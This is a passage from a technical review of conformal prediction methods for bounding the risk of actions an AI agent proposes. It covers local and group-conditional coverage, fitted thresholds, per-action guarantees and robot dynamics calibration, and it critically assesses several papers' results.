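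For the random-centre method with a fixed score, the first part is zero, the second is of order 1/√(nh^d) and the third is of order h, where h is the bandwidth. Guan's method compares local ranks, which would have the same distribution at every state with unlimited data, so the mismatch is zero. But the method has to estimate the ranks from nearby cases, which adds an error of order 1/√(nh^d) + h. The two methods therefore have the same rate up to logarithmic factors, and the best bandwidth gives n^(−1/(d+2)) for both.

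The theorem assumes bounded scores whose distribution at each state has no jumps, and a minimum density for the scores in the weighted population. A second version bounds the gap averaged over states and requires the estimated score quantiles to be accurate only on average. Both versions average over calibration sets but still contain a noise term, apparently because the proofs add up the sizes of threshold errors, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

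**A bound for the calibration set at hand.** Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, remove the average over calibration sets. They study the random-centre method with a localizer that gives no weight to cases beyond distance h. For all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, the coverage gap is at most a constant times

h^β + √(log(4/δ) / (n p h^d)) + log(4/δ) / (n p h^d).

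Here p is the lowest density of states in the population, so n p h^d is roughly the smallest number of cases expected in any neighbourhood. The exponent β is at most 1. At β = 1 the first term corresponds to the speed limit L, and smaller values allow steeper changes over short distances. The bound holds simultaneously at every state within h of the random centre. It requires the score to have a bounded density at each state, and n to be large enough. Conrad and colleagues also show that, under further conditions, the prediction set is close in length to the set with the correct threshold.

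With δ = 0.1, p = 1, β = 1, a constant of 1 and a million calibration cases, the best bandwidth in two dimensions is about 0.04 and the bound on the gap is 9 percentage points, nearly twice a tolerated error rate of 5%. In ten dimensions, the best bandwidth rises to about 0.47 and the bound to 56 points. Actual gaps may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

The last two theorems don't directly cover a yes-or-no harm outcome, because its scores take only two values at each state. The counting rule allows a simpler calculation. If LR = 0.02 and the true risk of a command is 12%, the average risk among its neighbours is at least 10%. By the table above, with 199 neighbours the agent runs this command under at most 0.4% of calibration sets. This is close to the bound on r(x, a) that the operator wanted, but it depends on L and applies to one state at a time. With a single calibration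 set and thousands of proposals, a few commands that are too risky may still get through by chance.

### Sharp boundaries and sparse regions

Risk often changes abruptly because of a rule. Suppose a company must keep records for 30 days, so deleting a record is always harmful before then and harmless afterwards. Risk drops from 1 to 0 at 30 days, and no finite L is large enough.

If the calibration set had equally many cases on both sides of the boundary, about half the neighbours of a proposal near it would be harmful, and the agent would almost always defer. The danger is greatest when harmful cases are rare. Suppose 19 in 20 calibration cases near the boundary involve older records, and the agent proposes to delete records just under 30 days old. About 5% of the neighbours are then harmful. With 19 neighbours, none is harmful in 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, of calibration sets, and for those sets the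 agent carries out a deletion that is certain to cause harm. Coverage at that state is therefore 62% instead of 95%. With 199 neighbours, the agent carries out the deletion for 46% of sets.

More calibration data narrows the strip of states where this happens, because the strip is about as wide as the neighbourhood radius, but the failure remains inside it. An operator who knows the rule can do better by calibrating separately on each side of the boundary, or by adding "within the retention period" as a feature and weighting it so heavily that cases on opposite sides are never neighbours.

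Sparse regions cause a different problem. The bound by Conrad and colleagues depends on the lowest density, p, but a bell-shaped distribution's density has no lower limit above zero. Where cases are 100 times rarer than usual, a rule with a fixed number of neighbours has to reach ten times as far in two dimensions, but only 1.6 times as far in ten, where the usual neighbourhood is already very wide. With a fixed bandwidth, the agent would usually defer in sparse regions instead of reaching further.

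### Choosing the distance

The choice of distance can matter more than the choice of k. Suppose harm depends on only one of ten recorded features, and the calibration set contains 10,000 evenly spread cases. If the distance counts all ten features equally, the 19 nearest cases span 53% of the range of the feature that matters. If it counts only that feature, they span 0.2%. If it leaves that feature out, the neighbours span the feature's whole range, and adding calibration data does not correct the threshold.

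Experiments on image classification show that an off-the-shelf distance can work poorly. In *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, Fuchs, Bary and Macq applied Guan's method to nine datasets, with 1,000 calibration images from each and a 90% coverage target. Their models place images and captions in a shared embedding space. The researchers first weighted each calibration image by its cosine similarity to the new image, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

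For one of the four models, with one minus the predicted probability as the score, the average prediction set was larger on seven datasets and smaller on two than with a single threshold. Raw cosine similarity distinguishes too weakly between near and distant images, since a calibration image with a similarity of 0.8 still gets 80% of the weight of an identical one.

Fuchs and colleagues then passed the similarity through an S-shaped curve, tuning its steepness and midpoint to give small sets. For satellite images, one tuned curve reduced the weight to 9% at a similarity of 0.9 and to 0.5% at 0.8. For photographs of food, the tuned curve was almost flat, so the method hardly localized. On a dataset of human actions, the average set contained 3.42 labels with a single threshold, 3.80 with raw cosine similarity and 3.32 with the tuned curve.

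Fuchs and colleagues tuned the curve on the labelled calibration images, which Guan's proof doesn't allow, so the usual coverage guarantee no longer strictly applies. Localizing made the sets smaller, but the average distance between each class's coverage and 90% stayed almost the same. This comparison doesn't measure coverage at a single state, because a class contains many different states, but it gives no sign that localizing helped the classes whose coverage was far from 90% with a single threshold.

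Min and colleagues describe a way to choose among scores and localizers that keeps the average coverage guarantee. It selects the candidate whose errors are hardest to predict from the state, because if coverage were correct at every state, the error rate would be the same everywhere. The selection has to treat the new case like the calibration cases, so the method repeats the selection for each possible outcome of the new case. For harm, this means running it twice, once assuming harm and once assuming no harm.

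### Learning the distance, or learning the score

*DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) learns the distance from labelled training images. It gives more weight to directions in the embedding along which the model's prediction changes quickly, then refits the model with the new distance and repeats.

DANCE uses two scores, each with a single threshold for all images rather than a local one. The first score for a label is the number of nearest neighbours one has to go through before finding an example of that label. The second measures how close the neighbours with that label are relative to the others. The prediction set contains the labels that pass both thresholds. Splitting α between the two scores gives marginal coverage of at least 1 − α, but no guarantee at a single state.

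All three methods below use the same learned features, so the comparison separates the benefit of using neighbours from that of better features. The figures are averages over 11 image datasets for one of the two models tested. "Class deviation" is the average distance between a class's coverage and the target, in percentage points.

| Method | Set size, 90% target | Set size, 95% target | Class deviation, 95% target |
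|---|---|---|---|
| DANCE | 2.49 | 4.96 | 5.4 |
| Single threshold on the model's probabilities | 2.23 | 5.28 | 5.9 |
| Local weighting of scores | 2.48 | 5.81 | 5.7 |

With good features, using neighbours added little. The single threshold gave the smallest sets at the 90% target, and DANCE did slightly better at 95%. The differences in class deviation are hard to interpret, because a class with ten test images would deviate by about 6 points on average even if its true coverage were exactly 95%.

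These experiments also used the calibration images as the pool of neighbours, so the formal guarantee does not hold, although separating the two sets gave similar results. Feng, Reich and colleagues warn that the method depends on how well the learned distance fits, and that in sparse regions it can treat distant, irrelevant images as neighbours.

The single threshold's strong performance fits an analysis by Conrad and colleagues. Suppose a score has the same 95th percentile at every state, as scores based on predicted quantiles are designed to have. Distant cases are then as informative about the threshold as near ones, so the bias term disappears. Only the noise remains, and it is smallest when the neighbourhood includes every case, which gives a single threshold. Min and colleagues find that for such scores the gap is of order 1/√n plus the error made in training the score. High dimension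 then makes training harder instead of calibration, and the operator may have far more data for training. Localizing is still useful to the extent that the trained score's 95th percentile varies between states.

A yes-or-no harm outcome can't meet this condition exactly. At a state with a 1% risk of harm, any fixed threshold gives coverage of 0%, 1%, 99% or 100%, so it can't give 95%. Adding a random number to the score could produce the values in between, but to get the same percentile at every state, the operator would already have to know r(x, a).

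## What weaker promises can be kept without smoothness assumptions?

The bounds on coverage at a single state all relied on a speed limit L, which we can't verify from calibration data. An operator unwilling to assume such a limit can settle for correct average coverage over each of many different mixes of states, rather than correct coverage at each state. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, showed how to guarantee this for a class of mixes that the operator chooses in advance.

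### Coverage under a class of reweightings

Coverage of exactly 1 − α at every state is equivalent to the equation

E[ f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f of the state,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the prediction set contains the true outcome and 0 otherwise. A function f that is never negative acts as a *reweighting*. States with f = 2 count twice as much as states with f = 1, and the equation says that coverage is 1 − α in the reweighted population. If coverage is right at every state, it is right in every mix of states. Conversely, if coverage is too low on some set of states, the function that is 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere violates the equation.

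No useful method can satisfy the equation for every f and every distribution, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for functions f in a chosen class F. If F contains only constants, the result is marginal coverage. Adding the function that is 1 for billing proposals and 0 for the rest gives coverage both within billing and outside it. The guarantee therefore still holds if the mix of the two changes, as it does with separate thresholds for each group. Most methods that aim at conditional coverage assume that the mix of states stays fixed, and Min and colleagues point out that these methods may lose even their average coverage when it shifts.

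If an agent acts only when the prediction set is exactly {no harm}, the guarantee limits P(acted and harmful) to α under every reweighting in F.

### Fitting the threshold with the pinball loss

The method replaces the single threshold q with a function of the state,

g(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_d φ_d(x),

where φ₁, …, φ_d are the functions that generate F, such as one indicator for each group. It chooses the coefficients by minimising the *pinball loss*. For a case with score s and threshold g, this loss is (1 − α)(s − g) if the score is at or above the threshold, and α(g − s) if it is below.

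With α = 0.05 and one threshold for 20 scores, raising the threshold slightly increases the loss by 0.05 per unit for each score below it and reduces the loss by 0.95 per unit for each score above it. These changes cancel when 19 scores are below the threshold and one is above, so the loss is smallest at the 95th percentile. *Quantile regression* minimises the same loss to fit a function that estimates the 95th percentile at each state.

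The new case has to be part of the fit, although its outcome is unknown:

1. Assume provisionally that the new case has outcome y, and compute its score.
2. Fit g to all n + 1 scores.
3. Keep y in the prediction set if its score is no larger than the fitted threshold at the new state.

For a harm outcome this takes two fits.

The proof uses the fact that the fitted threshold g minimises the total pinball loss. Let f be any non-negative function in F, and raise g by εf for a tiny ε > 0. This adds εα f(Xᵢ) to the loss for every case whose score is at or below its threshold and subtracts ε(1 − α) f(Xᵢ) for every case above. The total loss can't fall, so the cases above their thresholds have at most a share α of the total f-weight. When y is the true outcome, the n + 1 cases are exchangeable and the fit doesn't depend on their order, so the same limit holds in expectation for the new case.

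If the operator left the new case out, the balance would hold only for the calibration cases, to which the coefficients were fitted. Gibbs and colleagues simulated this version, which Christopher Jung and co-authors had proposed for overlapping groups. Its coverage fell noticeably below the target when there was one coefficient for every 10 or 20 calibration cases. With the new case included, average coverage did not fall below the target.

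### Two overlapping groups

Suppose a proposal can concern billing, a new customer, both or neither. The class F is generated by a constant and one indicator for each group. The threshold is then β₀ for proposals in neither group, β₀ + β₁ for billing alone, β₀ + β₂ for a new customer alone, and β₀ + β₁ + β₂ for both.

With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the fit puts about 50 of the 1,000 scores above their thresholds. If each group has 200 members, about 10 of those 50 scores belong to each group. The table shows two ways to meet these totals.

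| Proposals | Cases | Errors if coverage is even | Errors the guarantee also permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 700 | 35 | 40 |
| Billing only | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| New customer only | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 5 | 10 |

The error rate can be 10% where two groups overlap, even though it is 5% in each group. This happens when being in both groups raises the correct threshold by more than the sum of the two separate increases. Suppose the correct thresholds are 0.3 for ordinary proposals, 0.5 for either group alone and 0.9 for both. No choice of three coefficients fits all four, because matching the first three gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7 for the overlap. The fitted threshold ends up too low for the overlap and too high for each group alone.

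Adding an indicator for the overlap would correct this, but it would give the four kinds of proposal four unrelated thresholds, as if the operator had calibrated each kind separately. With ten yes-or-no attributes, separate calibration requires up to 1,024 groups, compared with 11 coefficients for the additive threshold.

Each group still needs at least 19 calibration cases at α = 0.05, as it would with its own threshold. With only 18, each unit increase in the billing coefficient adds at most 18 × 0.05 = 0.90 to the loss from the calibration cases and subtracts 0.95 from the loss on a new billing case above the threshold. The fitted threshold therefore rises to any score assumed for the new case, and the agent defers.

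Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that no deterministic rule can avoid this using only the group's own cases. If 18 harmless proposals and one harmful one are in random order, the harmful one is last with probability 1/19, or 5.3%. A rule that ever acts after seeing 18 harmless cases can therefore break a 5% limit if the harmful proposal's score is low enough to pass.

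They also extend guarantees for overlapping groups from coverage to bounded losses such as harm. One of their two methods applies the strictest threshold among the groups that contain the proposal, much like the rule that Barber and colleagues use for balls. The other calibrates the combined rule directly. Neither method was consistently better in their experiments.

An operator can also correct the risk score instead of the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* adds a fitted correction to predictions for each group. Applied to a risk score, this makes the average score nearly match the average risk in every group that is common enough, even when groups overlap. The proposals that score lowest within a group could still be riskier than their scores indicate.

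### From groups to neighbourhoods

The operator may not know which groups matter, so Gibbs and colleagues also allow classes built from a *kernel*, a function such as K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²) that forms a smooth bump around each state. The threshold is then a weighted sum of bumps centred on the cases, plus any group terms the operator wants to keep.

A threshold with a bump for every case can fit every score exactly. Any score the operator assumed for the new case would then lie on the threshold, so the prediction set would contain every outcome. To prevent this, the method adds a penalty λ‖g_K‖² to the loss, where g_K is the part of the threshold made of bumps and the norm grows as that part becomes larger or rougher. The penalty does not apply to the group terms, so their coverage guarantee still holds in full.

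For other reweightings, the penalty causes an error. If f_K is the bump part of a non-negative reweighting f, coverage under f is at least

1 − α − 2λ E⟨g_K, f_K⟩ / E[f(X)],

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product that belongs to the kernel. When f is a single bump centred at x, ⟨g_K, f_K⟩ is simply g_K(x), the height of the bump part of the threshold at x. Suppose λ = 0.01, g_K(x) = 0.2, and the bump's average height over the calibration cases is 0.1. The shortfall is then about 2 × 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.1, or 4 percentage points. Coverage is too low where the fit has raised the threshold, because the penalty held it back, and too high where the fit has lowered it.

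The operator can estimate this error from a single fit to the calibration data. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate to order √(d log(n)/n), where d is the number of unpenalised functions, for all reweightings in the class that are not too large or too concentrated. The lower bound above holds for every distribution, but this accuracy result requires regularity conditions, such as the expected loss curving upwards enough near its minimum. Coverage can also exceed the bound because some scores lie exactly on the threshold. In an experiment with 650 calibration cases, this added about half a percentage point.

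A similar result covers all reweightings f that change gradually with the state. If f changes by at most M per unit of distance, coverage falls short by at most λM / E[f(X)]. The reweighting, which the operator chooses, must be smooth, but the unknown outcome probabilities need not be. Gibbs and colleagues prefer kernels in practice because this version can produce very conservative sets when the state has more than a few dimensions.

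### Tests on real data

Gibbs and colleagues predicted violent-crime rates for US communities. They used 200 random splits, each with 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. The class F contained a constant, the population shares of four racial groups, and a penalised kernel part. The fitted threshold met the 90% target on average and also when they reweighted communities by each racial share, while a single threshold met it only on average.

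They then estimated coverage around individual communities. The estimated coverage was too low for communities with older populations and too high for those with high incomes. They checked the estimates for two communities against the test data, and both were close to the actual coverage. However, each bump spread its weight over the equivalent of about 275 of the 694 test communities, so the check gives little evidence about coverage at a single state.

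With the same kernel, Guan's method also missed the target around these two communities by similar amounts, but it gives no estimate of the miss.

A second test used images from 51 laboratory experiments, showing cells that had received one of 1,339 genetic treatments. Conditions differ between experiments, but a new image is not labelled with its experiment. Gibbs and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the experiment and used its probabilities as the functions φ. Coverage was then close to 90% across the 14 experiments tested and across the cell types, whereas a single threshold gave very uneven coverage.

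Adding functions can make the intervals worse even when the functions are useless. In a simulation where no feature was related to the outcome, adding features lengthened the intervals and increased the largest coverage error, given the calibration set, under reweighting by any single feature.

### Compared with nearest-neighbour thresholds

A nearest-neighbour method needs a distance and either a number of neighbours or a bandwidth. A fitted threshold needs a list of functions. Choosing these functions requires more knowledge of the application, but it lets the operator name the groups that must be safe. The kernel version needs a distance and a penalty, and can also include a list of groups.

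Without smoothness, Guan's method guarantees only the average, and the random-centre method's guarantee for a group weakens near the group's edge. A fitted threshold's guarantee does not weaken in this way for groups in its class, however thin or scattered they are, but there is no guarantee for groups outside that class. All these guarantees hold on average over calibration sets.

Liu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *SpeedCP*, measured the running time of the kernel version. Their method solves the same kind of regression, but tracks how the solution changes with the penalty or the assumed score instead of refitting at each value. They predicted properties of molecules from three datasets with a 90% coverage target, after reducing a 64-dimensional embedding to three dimensions. The table gives average interval lengths for each dataset and running times for the first.

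| Method | QM9 | QM7b | ESOL | Seconds, QM9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.80 | under 0.01 |
| Random centre | 1.55 | 1.29 | 2.25 | 1.2 |
| Kernel version, original solver | 1.92 | 1.45 | 2.68 | 1,531 |
| Kernel version, SpeedCP | 1.14 | 0.90 | 1.79 | 31 |

The single threshold also gave short intervals, but its coverage fell below 90% in some regions. Liu and colleagues attribute the original solver's longer intervals to inexact, conservative solutions. The difference between the last two rows therefore reflects software and tuning more than the guarantee. The method needs much less computation without a kernel, because most of the computation is a single regression on the calibration cases and each new case needs only a quick update.

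In another test, on brain scans with 256 features, the random-centre method weighted all calibration cases almost equally. Its results matched a single threshold's, with 88.8% coverage for scans that the model classed as healthy. SpeedCP with a separate term for each predicted class reached 90.2% coverage for scans classed as healthy and 90.1% for predicted tumours.

### Limiting the size of the error across neighbourhoods

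Lee and Ren keep a single threshold but choose it by a stricter criterion than the average error rate. The operator specifies a class of reweightings, such as bumps around every state, and a probability distribution over them. Let e(f) be the error rate under reweighting f. The *Lᵏ-coverage* guarantee is

(E[e(f)ᵏ])^(1/k) ≤ α,

where the expectation runs over random reweightings and also over calibration sets. At k = 1 this limits only the average error rate. Larger values of k penalise large errors more heavily, and as k grows the condition approaches a limit on every reweighting in the class.

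Suppose billing makes up 5% of proposals, all errors occur in billing, and each neighbourhood lies either entirely inside billing or entirely outside it. With α = 0.05, a bound on the ordinary average allows billing to have an error rate of 100%. The maximum falls to 0.05/√0.05, or about 22%, at k = 2, and to about 14% at k = 3. More generally, with α = 0.1 and k = 2, at most a quarter of reweightings can have an error rate of 20% or more.

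Lee and Ren control the square of an error rate by using pairs of cases, since two independent cases drawn under the same reweighting f are both errors with probability e(f)². Their method draws a random reweighting for each pair of calibration cases and picks the smallest threshold at which the weighted share of double errors, plus a correction for the new case, is at most α². The guarantee holds for every distribution, with the technical change that the method estimates the average of each f from training data.

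Using pairs requires a lot of data because a pair counts only if both cases fall in the same neighbourhood. If each neighbourhood holds a tenth of the states and α = 0.05, getting a finite threshold requires roughly 80,000 calibration cases. Larger values of k require far more, and Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 for most purposes.

The experiment used 2,000 calibration cases, wide bumps and an error limit of 20%, with noise five times larger in one fifth of the states than elsewhere. With the plain prediction error as the score, a single conformal threshold failed badly in the noisy fifth. The L² threshold lengthened all intervals and reduced the error rate at most states. By a rough calculation for this design, it lowers the error rate in the noisy fifth from about 70% to a little under 60%. A single threshold can't do much better without making the intervals far too long everywhere else. When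 the score already allowed for the noise, the two methods gave similar intervals.

### Groups that depend on the outcome

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends fitted thresholds to groups defined by both the state and the outcome. One such group is harmful billing proposals, and coverage within it limits P(acted given harmful) for billing. Membership can also be fractional. If nobody records whether a customer is a business, but the data imply a 70% chance that it is one, the case counts as 0.7 of a member.

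The main version leaves out the new case, so a single regression serves all later proposals. It comes with a high-probability guarantee: for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, coverage in a group of probability p is within

(1/p) × (C√(d/n) + d/n + max(α, 1 − α) √(2 log(4/δ)/n))

of the target, where d is the number of groups and C is an unspecified constant. The order √(d/n) is the best possible. But with 10,000 calibration cases, α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and a group that makes up 10% of cases, the last term alone allows an error of 26 percentage points. A second version includes the new case and reduces the error to order d/n, averaged over calibration sets, at the cost of new regressions for every case. Both error bounds require scores without ties, which the operator can ensure by adding a little random noise.

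Bairaktari and colleagues tested their method on online comments, using 16 overlapping groups defined by the people a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. Their method had the smallest average coverage error with more than 500 calibration cases per group, but with 250, separate thresholds for toxic and non-toxic comments did better.

### Updating a threshold function online

All of these methods calibrate on a fixed set of past cases. Zecchin and Simeone, in *Localized Adaptive Risk Control*, instead update the threshold function after every case. If the loss at step t is Lₜ, the method changes the threshold at every state x by

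ηₜ(Lₜ − α) × (1 + k(Xₜ, x)),

where ηₜ is a shrinking step size and k is a kernel, and it slowly fades the earlier bumps. For an agent with α = 0.05, a harmful action makes the rule stricter everywhere, and most of all for similar proposals. Any other step relaxes it by a nineteenth as much. A deferred proposal counts as zero loss, so the operator doesn't need to know what would have happened if the agent had acted.

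For any sequence of cases, even one an adversary chose, the average loss over T steps differs from α by at most a term of order 1/√T plus κB, where κ is the height of the kernel and B is the largest possible loss. Without a kernel, κ is zero and the average loss converges to α, as it does for the earlier single-threshold method. Zecchin and Simeone used κ = 1 and losses of at most 1 in their experiments, so κB is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing for those experiments. For independent draws from one distribution, they prove a limit under each reweighting, but this limit also includes a term that grows with κ.

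The experimental results were better than the theorem guarantees. Zecchin and Simeone calibrated a model that marks tumours, using 2,098 images from five collections and a target of missing 10% of the tumour. The long-run average reached the target with and without localizing. On held-out images, the model missed between 8% and 32% with a single threshold, depending on the collection. The localized version made these rates much more similar by marking larger areas in the hardest collection. The localized version has to store every past state, so its memory use grows for as long as it runs, but Zecchin and Simeone also describe a variant that uses less memory and is somewhat less accurate.

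## How can a guarantee hold for each action taken?

So far, the proposed command has been one more part of the state. But when an agent chooses between several commands, the choice also determines the cases in which each command runs. An operator might then ask for either of two things:

- Among all cases in which the agent chooses action a, at most a share α end in harm.
- Action a, taken in the present state x, has a risk r(x, a) of at most α.

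If r(x, a) stays below a limit in every state where the agent chooses a, its average over those states does too, so the second demand implies the first, but the first does not imply the second. In the earlier example, 95% of proposals carried a 1% risk of harm, and the rest, which touched billing records, carried an 80% risk. If all the proposals are deletions and the agent runs them all, "delete" meets a 5% limit on average, even though the risk of deleting a billing record is far above 5%.

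The weaker demand is still stricter than a limit on all decisions together, under which enough harmless archiving could make up for dangerous deletions.

### Choosing an action from a prediction set

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study how a cautious decision maker should act on a prediction set. Each action a has a utility u(a, y) when the outcome is y. The table shows the utilities that Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, used for patients with chest X-rays. (ChatGPT generated the numbers, so they have no clinical authority.)

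| True diagnosis | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The *max-min rule* selects the action with the highest minimum utility across the diagnoses in the prediction set. If the set is {normal}, the rule selects "no action", which has utility 10. If the set is {normal, pneumonia}, the minimum utilities are 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for testing, so the rule selects testing. With these utilities, any set of two or more diagnoses leads to testing.

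The lowest utility of the chosen action is its *certificate*, ν(x). Whenever the set contains the true diagnosis, the patient's utility is at least ν(x). Marginal coverage therefore gives

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where a(X) is the chosen action. Kiyani and colleagues prove that for α below 0.5, no other rule that sees only the prediction set has a better worst case. They also prove that a suitably designed set loses nothing. Even someone who knew the full distribution and wanted the highest average certificate under this constraint could reach it by applying the max-min rule to the right sets.

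The rule ignores outcomes outside the set, however bad they are. Suppose the set is {no harm}, deleting a table costs 0 if no harm follows and 1,000 if it does, and archiving always costs 5. The max-min rule deletes the table. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, instead minimise the worst possible expected loss, which is

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

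with the second term counted only when it is positive. At α = 0.05, deletion has a worst expected loss of 50, so the agent archives the table. The formula assumes that the set has coverage 1 − α at every state. Their practical method guarantees only marginal coverage, but in their experiments it made fewer critical mistakes than the max-min rule, especially where errors outside the set were costly.

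### One threshold for each action

The certificate holds on average over patients, so its failures could all occur among those who receive the same action. Zhu and colleagues require coverage of at least 1 − α among the patients who receive each action.

The prediction sets determine the actions, so the group of patients assigned to each action changes during calibration. For example, adding a second diagnosis to a patient's set can move her from "no action" to "additional testing". If the policy were fixed in advance, the operator could treat the actions as groups and calibrate each one separately.

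The earlier method by Kiyani and colleagues, *risk-averse calibration* or RAC, balances utility against coverage with a single price λ. For each patient it chooses the coverage level t, judged by the model's own probabilities, that maximises the guaranteed utility plus λt. A higher price leads to larger sets. Zhu and colleagues' method, AC-RAC, gives each action a its own price λₐ, which serves as that action's threshold:

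1. For each action a and each case (x, y), compute a score: the lowest λₐ at which the prediction set for action a contains y.
2. Assume provisionally that the new patient has diagnosis y, and add her to the calibration cases.
3. Fit all the thresholds together with the pinball loss, as in the fitted thresholds of Gibbs and colleagues. This aims to place each λₐ at the 95th percentile of the scores among cases that receive action a, when α = 0.05. The actions are recomputed at every step of the fit.
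4. Keep y if the patient's set at the fitted thresholds contains it. After trying every diagnosis, apply the max-min rule to those that remain.

Their theorem states that for exchangeable data and every action a,

P(Y ∈ C(X) | the rule chooses a) ≥ 1 − α.

As stated, the theorem can't hold for every distribution. Suppose the outcome is harm or no harm, and running a command is better than deferring if no harm follows but much worse if it does. The agent then runs the command only when the prediction set is {no harm}, so the theorem would limit P(harmful given acted) to α. The counterexample to the LEC rule for accepted answers, in which every action has a 6% chance of harm, therefore applies here too.

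The proof has a gap because the action it conditions on may not be the action taken. The proof fits the thresholds with the new patient's true diagnosis included, and groups cases by the actions that this fit selects. In practice nobody knows the diagnosis, and the max-min rule applied to the final set may choose a different action. With many calibration cases, one diagnosis should rarely change the fit enough to change the action, so the error is probably small for common actions.

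An operator who needs an exact guarantee can freeze the policy first and use the calibration set only to adjust the certificate for each action. The rank argument then applies within each action's group. But the operator learns only how badly an action may turn out. Vetoing actions with poor certificates would change the policy and bring back the original problem.

Guaranteeing coverage for each action can also reduce utility. Suppose a specialised action is excellent for a few easy cases and poor elsewhere, while a default action is moderately good everywhere. The best policy would use the specialised action only on the easy cases. Zhu and colleagues show that AC-RAC may use the default for some of them, because it needs coverage in whatever group its own sets create.

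### What the tests of AC-RAC found

On 4,234 test X-rays with α = 0.05, RAC made critical errors (decisions with a very bad outcome) for 3.99% of patients, compared with 0.35% for AC-RAC. Zhu and colleagues argue that excessive caution does not explain the reduction, because the average prediction set grew only from 3.25 to 3.37 diagnoses.

The actions chosen suggest otherwise. AC-RAC sent 91% of patients for additional testing and chose "no action" for 4.9%, while RAC sent 68% for testing and chose "no action" for 30.9%. RAC's figures are also inconsistent. It chose an action other than testing for 31.6% of patients. Such a choice requires a set with a single diagnosis, so RAC's sets could contain at most 3.05 diagnoses on average.

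In a separate test of coverage for one rare action, AC-RAC reached 92.7% and RAC 87.1%, both below the 95% target. Zhu and colleagues don't name the action, but the numbers fit "no action" if all critical errors occurred there. RAC made critical errors for 3.99% of all patients, which is 12.9% of the 30.9% it left alone. AC-RAC made them for 0.35%, which is 7.2% of the 4.9% it left alone. On that reading, about 15 of the 206 patients whom AC-RAC left alone were ill, when the target allows about ten, though a single split of the data could produce that shortfall by chance. Most of the drop in critical errors would also come from leaving fewer patients alone, because even with RAC's error rate among those patients, AC-RAC would have made critical errors for only about 0.6% of all patients.

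When Zhu and colleagues reduced the rare action's share of the calibration data to 0.1%, its coverage stayed at about 93%, which they present as a sign of stability. However, 0.1% of roughly 2,100 calibration images is two cases, and a 95% guarantee based on an action's own cases needs at least 19. The stable coverage must come from something other than calibration, most likely the model's scores, which were the same throughout.

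Another advantage of AC-RAC is that it chose quarantine for 115 patients, while RAC and the other baselines never did. An action that a policy never takes has no error rate, so a policy can meet an error limit on every action it uses by avoiding the difficult ones.

The second dataset contained film ratings from 1 to 5. The utility of recommending a film was its rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. Zhu and colleagues report that AC-RAC met the 5% limit for both actions, with average utility within 5% of RAC's. Coverage has no practical value for "do not recommend", because the utility is 0 whatever the rating. The same is often true of deferring, so an operator whose agent can defer could require coverage only for actions that can do harm.

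### Regions of states and actions

With a separate threshold for each action, the guarantee still averages over all the states where the agent takes that action. To come closer to r(x, a), calibration has to be local in both state and action. A nearest-neighbour rule can do this if its distance covers both, but the operator then has to decide, for example, whether deleting a table is closer to archiving that same table or to deleting a similar one.

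Marques and Berenson (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, use a decision tree to decide this. Their method, LUCCa, calibrates a robot's predictions of its own movement. The model predicts a normal distribution for the next state, and the nonconformity score is the distance from the predicted mean to the true next state, measured relative to the predicted spread.

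1. Split the calibration data into two parts.
2. On the first part, fit a decision tree that predicts the score from the state and the action. The tree divides the joint space into regions within which the scores are similar, such as fast movement in one corridor.
3. On the second part, compute an ordinary conformal threshold in each region.
4. When the robot considers an action, find its region and stretch or shrink the predicted distribution to match that threshold.

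For every region R, the next state lies in the resulting prediction set with probability at least 1 − α, given that the state and action lie in R. The regions are fixed before the second part of the data is used, so the plain rank argument applies and no correction like Guan's is needed. The tree also learns which features matter, because it splits only where doing so makes the scores more alike. It can follow a sharp boundary that a ball of neighbours would straddle, provided the boundary shows up in the first part of the data.

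The guarantee is still an average over each region, and it assumes that state-action pairs arise in the same way as the calibration pairs. This may not hold when a robot chooses its actions. In the LUCCa experiments, the planner compared 4,096 sampled plans at every step. If a planner tends to pick the fastest movements within a region, and these have larger errors, coverage for the chosen actions can be below 1 − α.

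The guarantee covers only the first step of a plan, except for linear models under further assumptions about the controller. It also applies to predictions and limits harm only indirectly. If the whole prediction set avoids every obstacle, the chance of a collision at that step, averaged over the region, is at most α.

Marques and Berenson tested LUCCa on a simulated point robot that moves in a plane by controlling its acceleration. On slippery ground, its movement at each step and its response to acceleration were 1.3 times what the model assumed. With α = 0.1 and 30 runs in each of four environments, the robot collided in 0% to 3% of runs with LUCCa and in 30% to 83% with the uncalibrated model. The results show that calibration reduced collisions, but not whether local calibration works better than a single calibrated threshold, because the comparison did not include one.

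### Calibrating by what the robot sees

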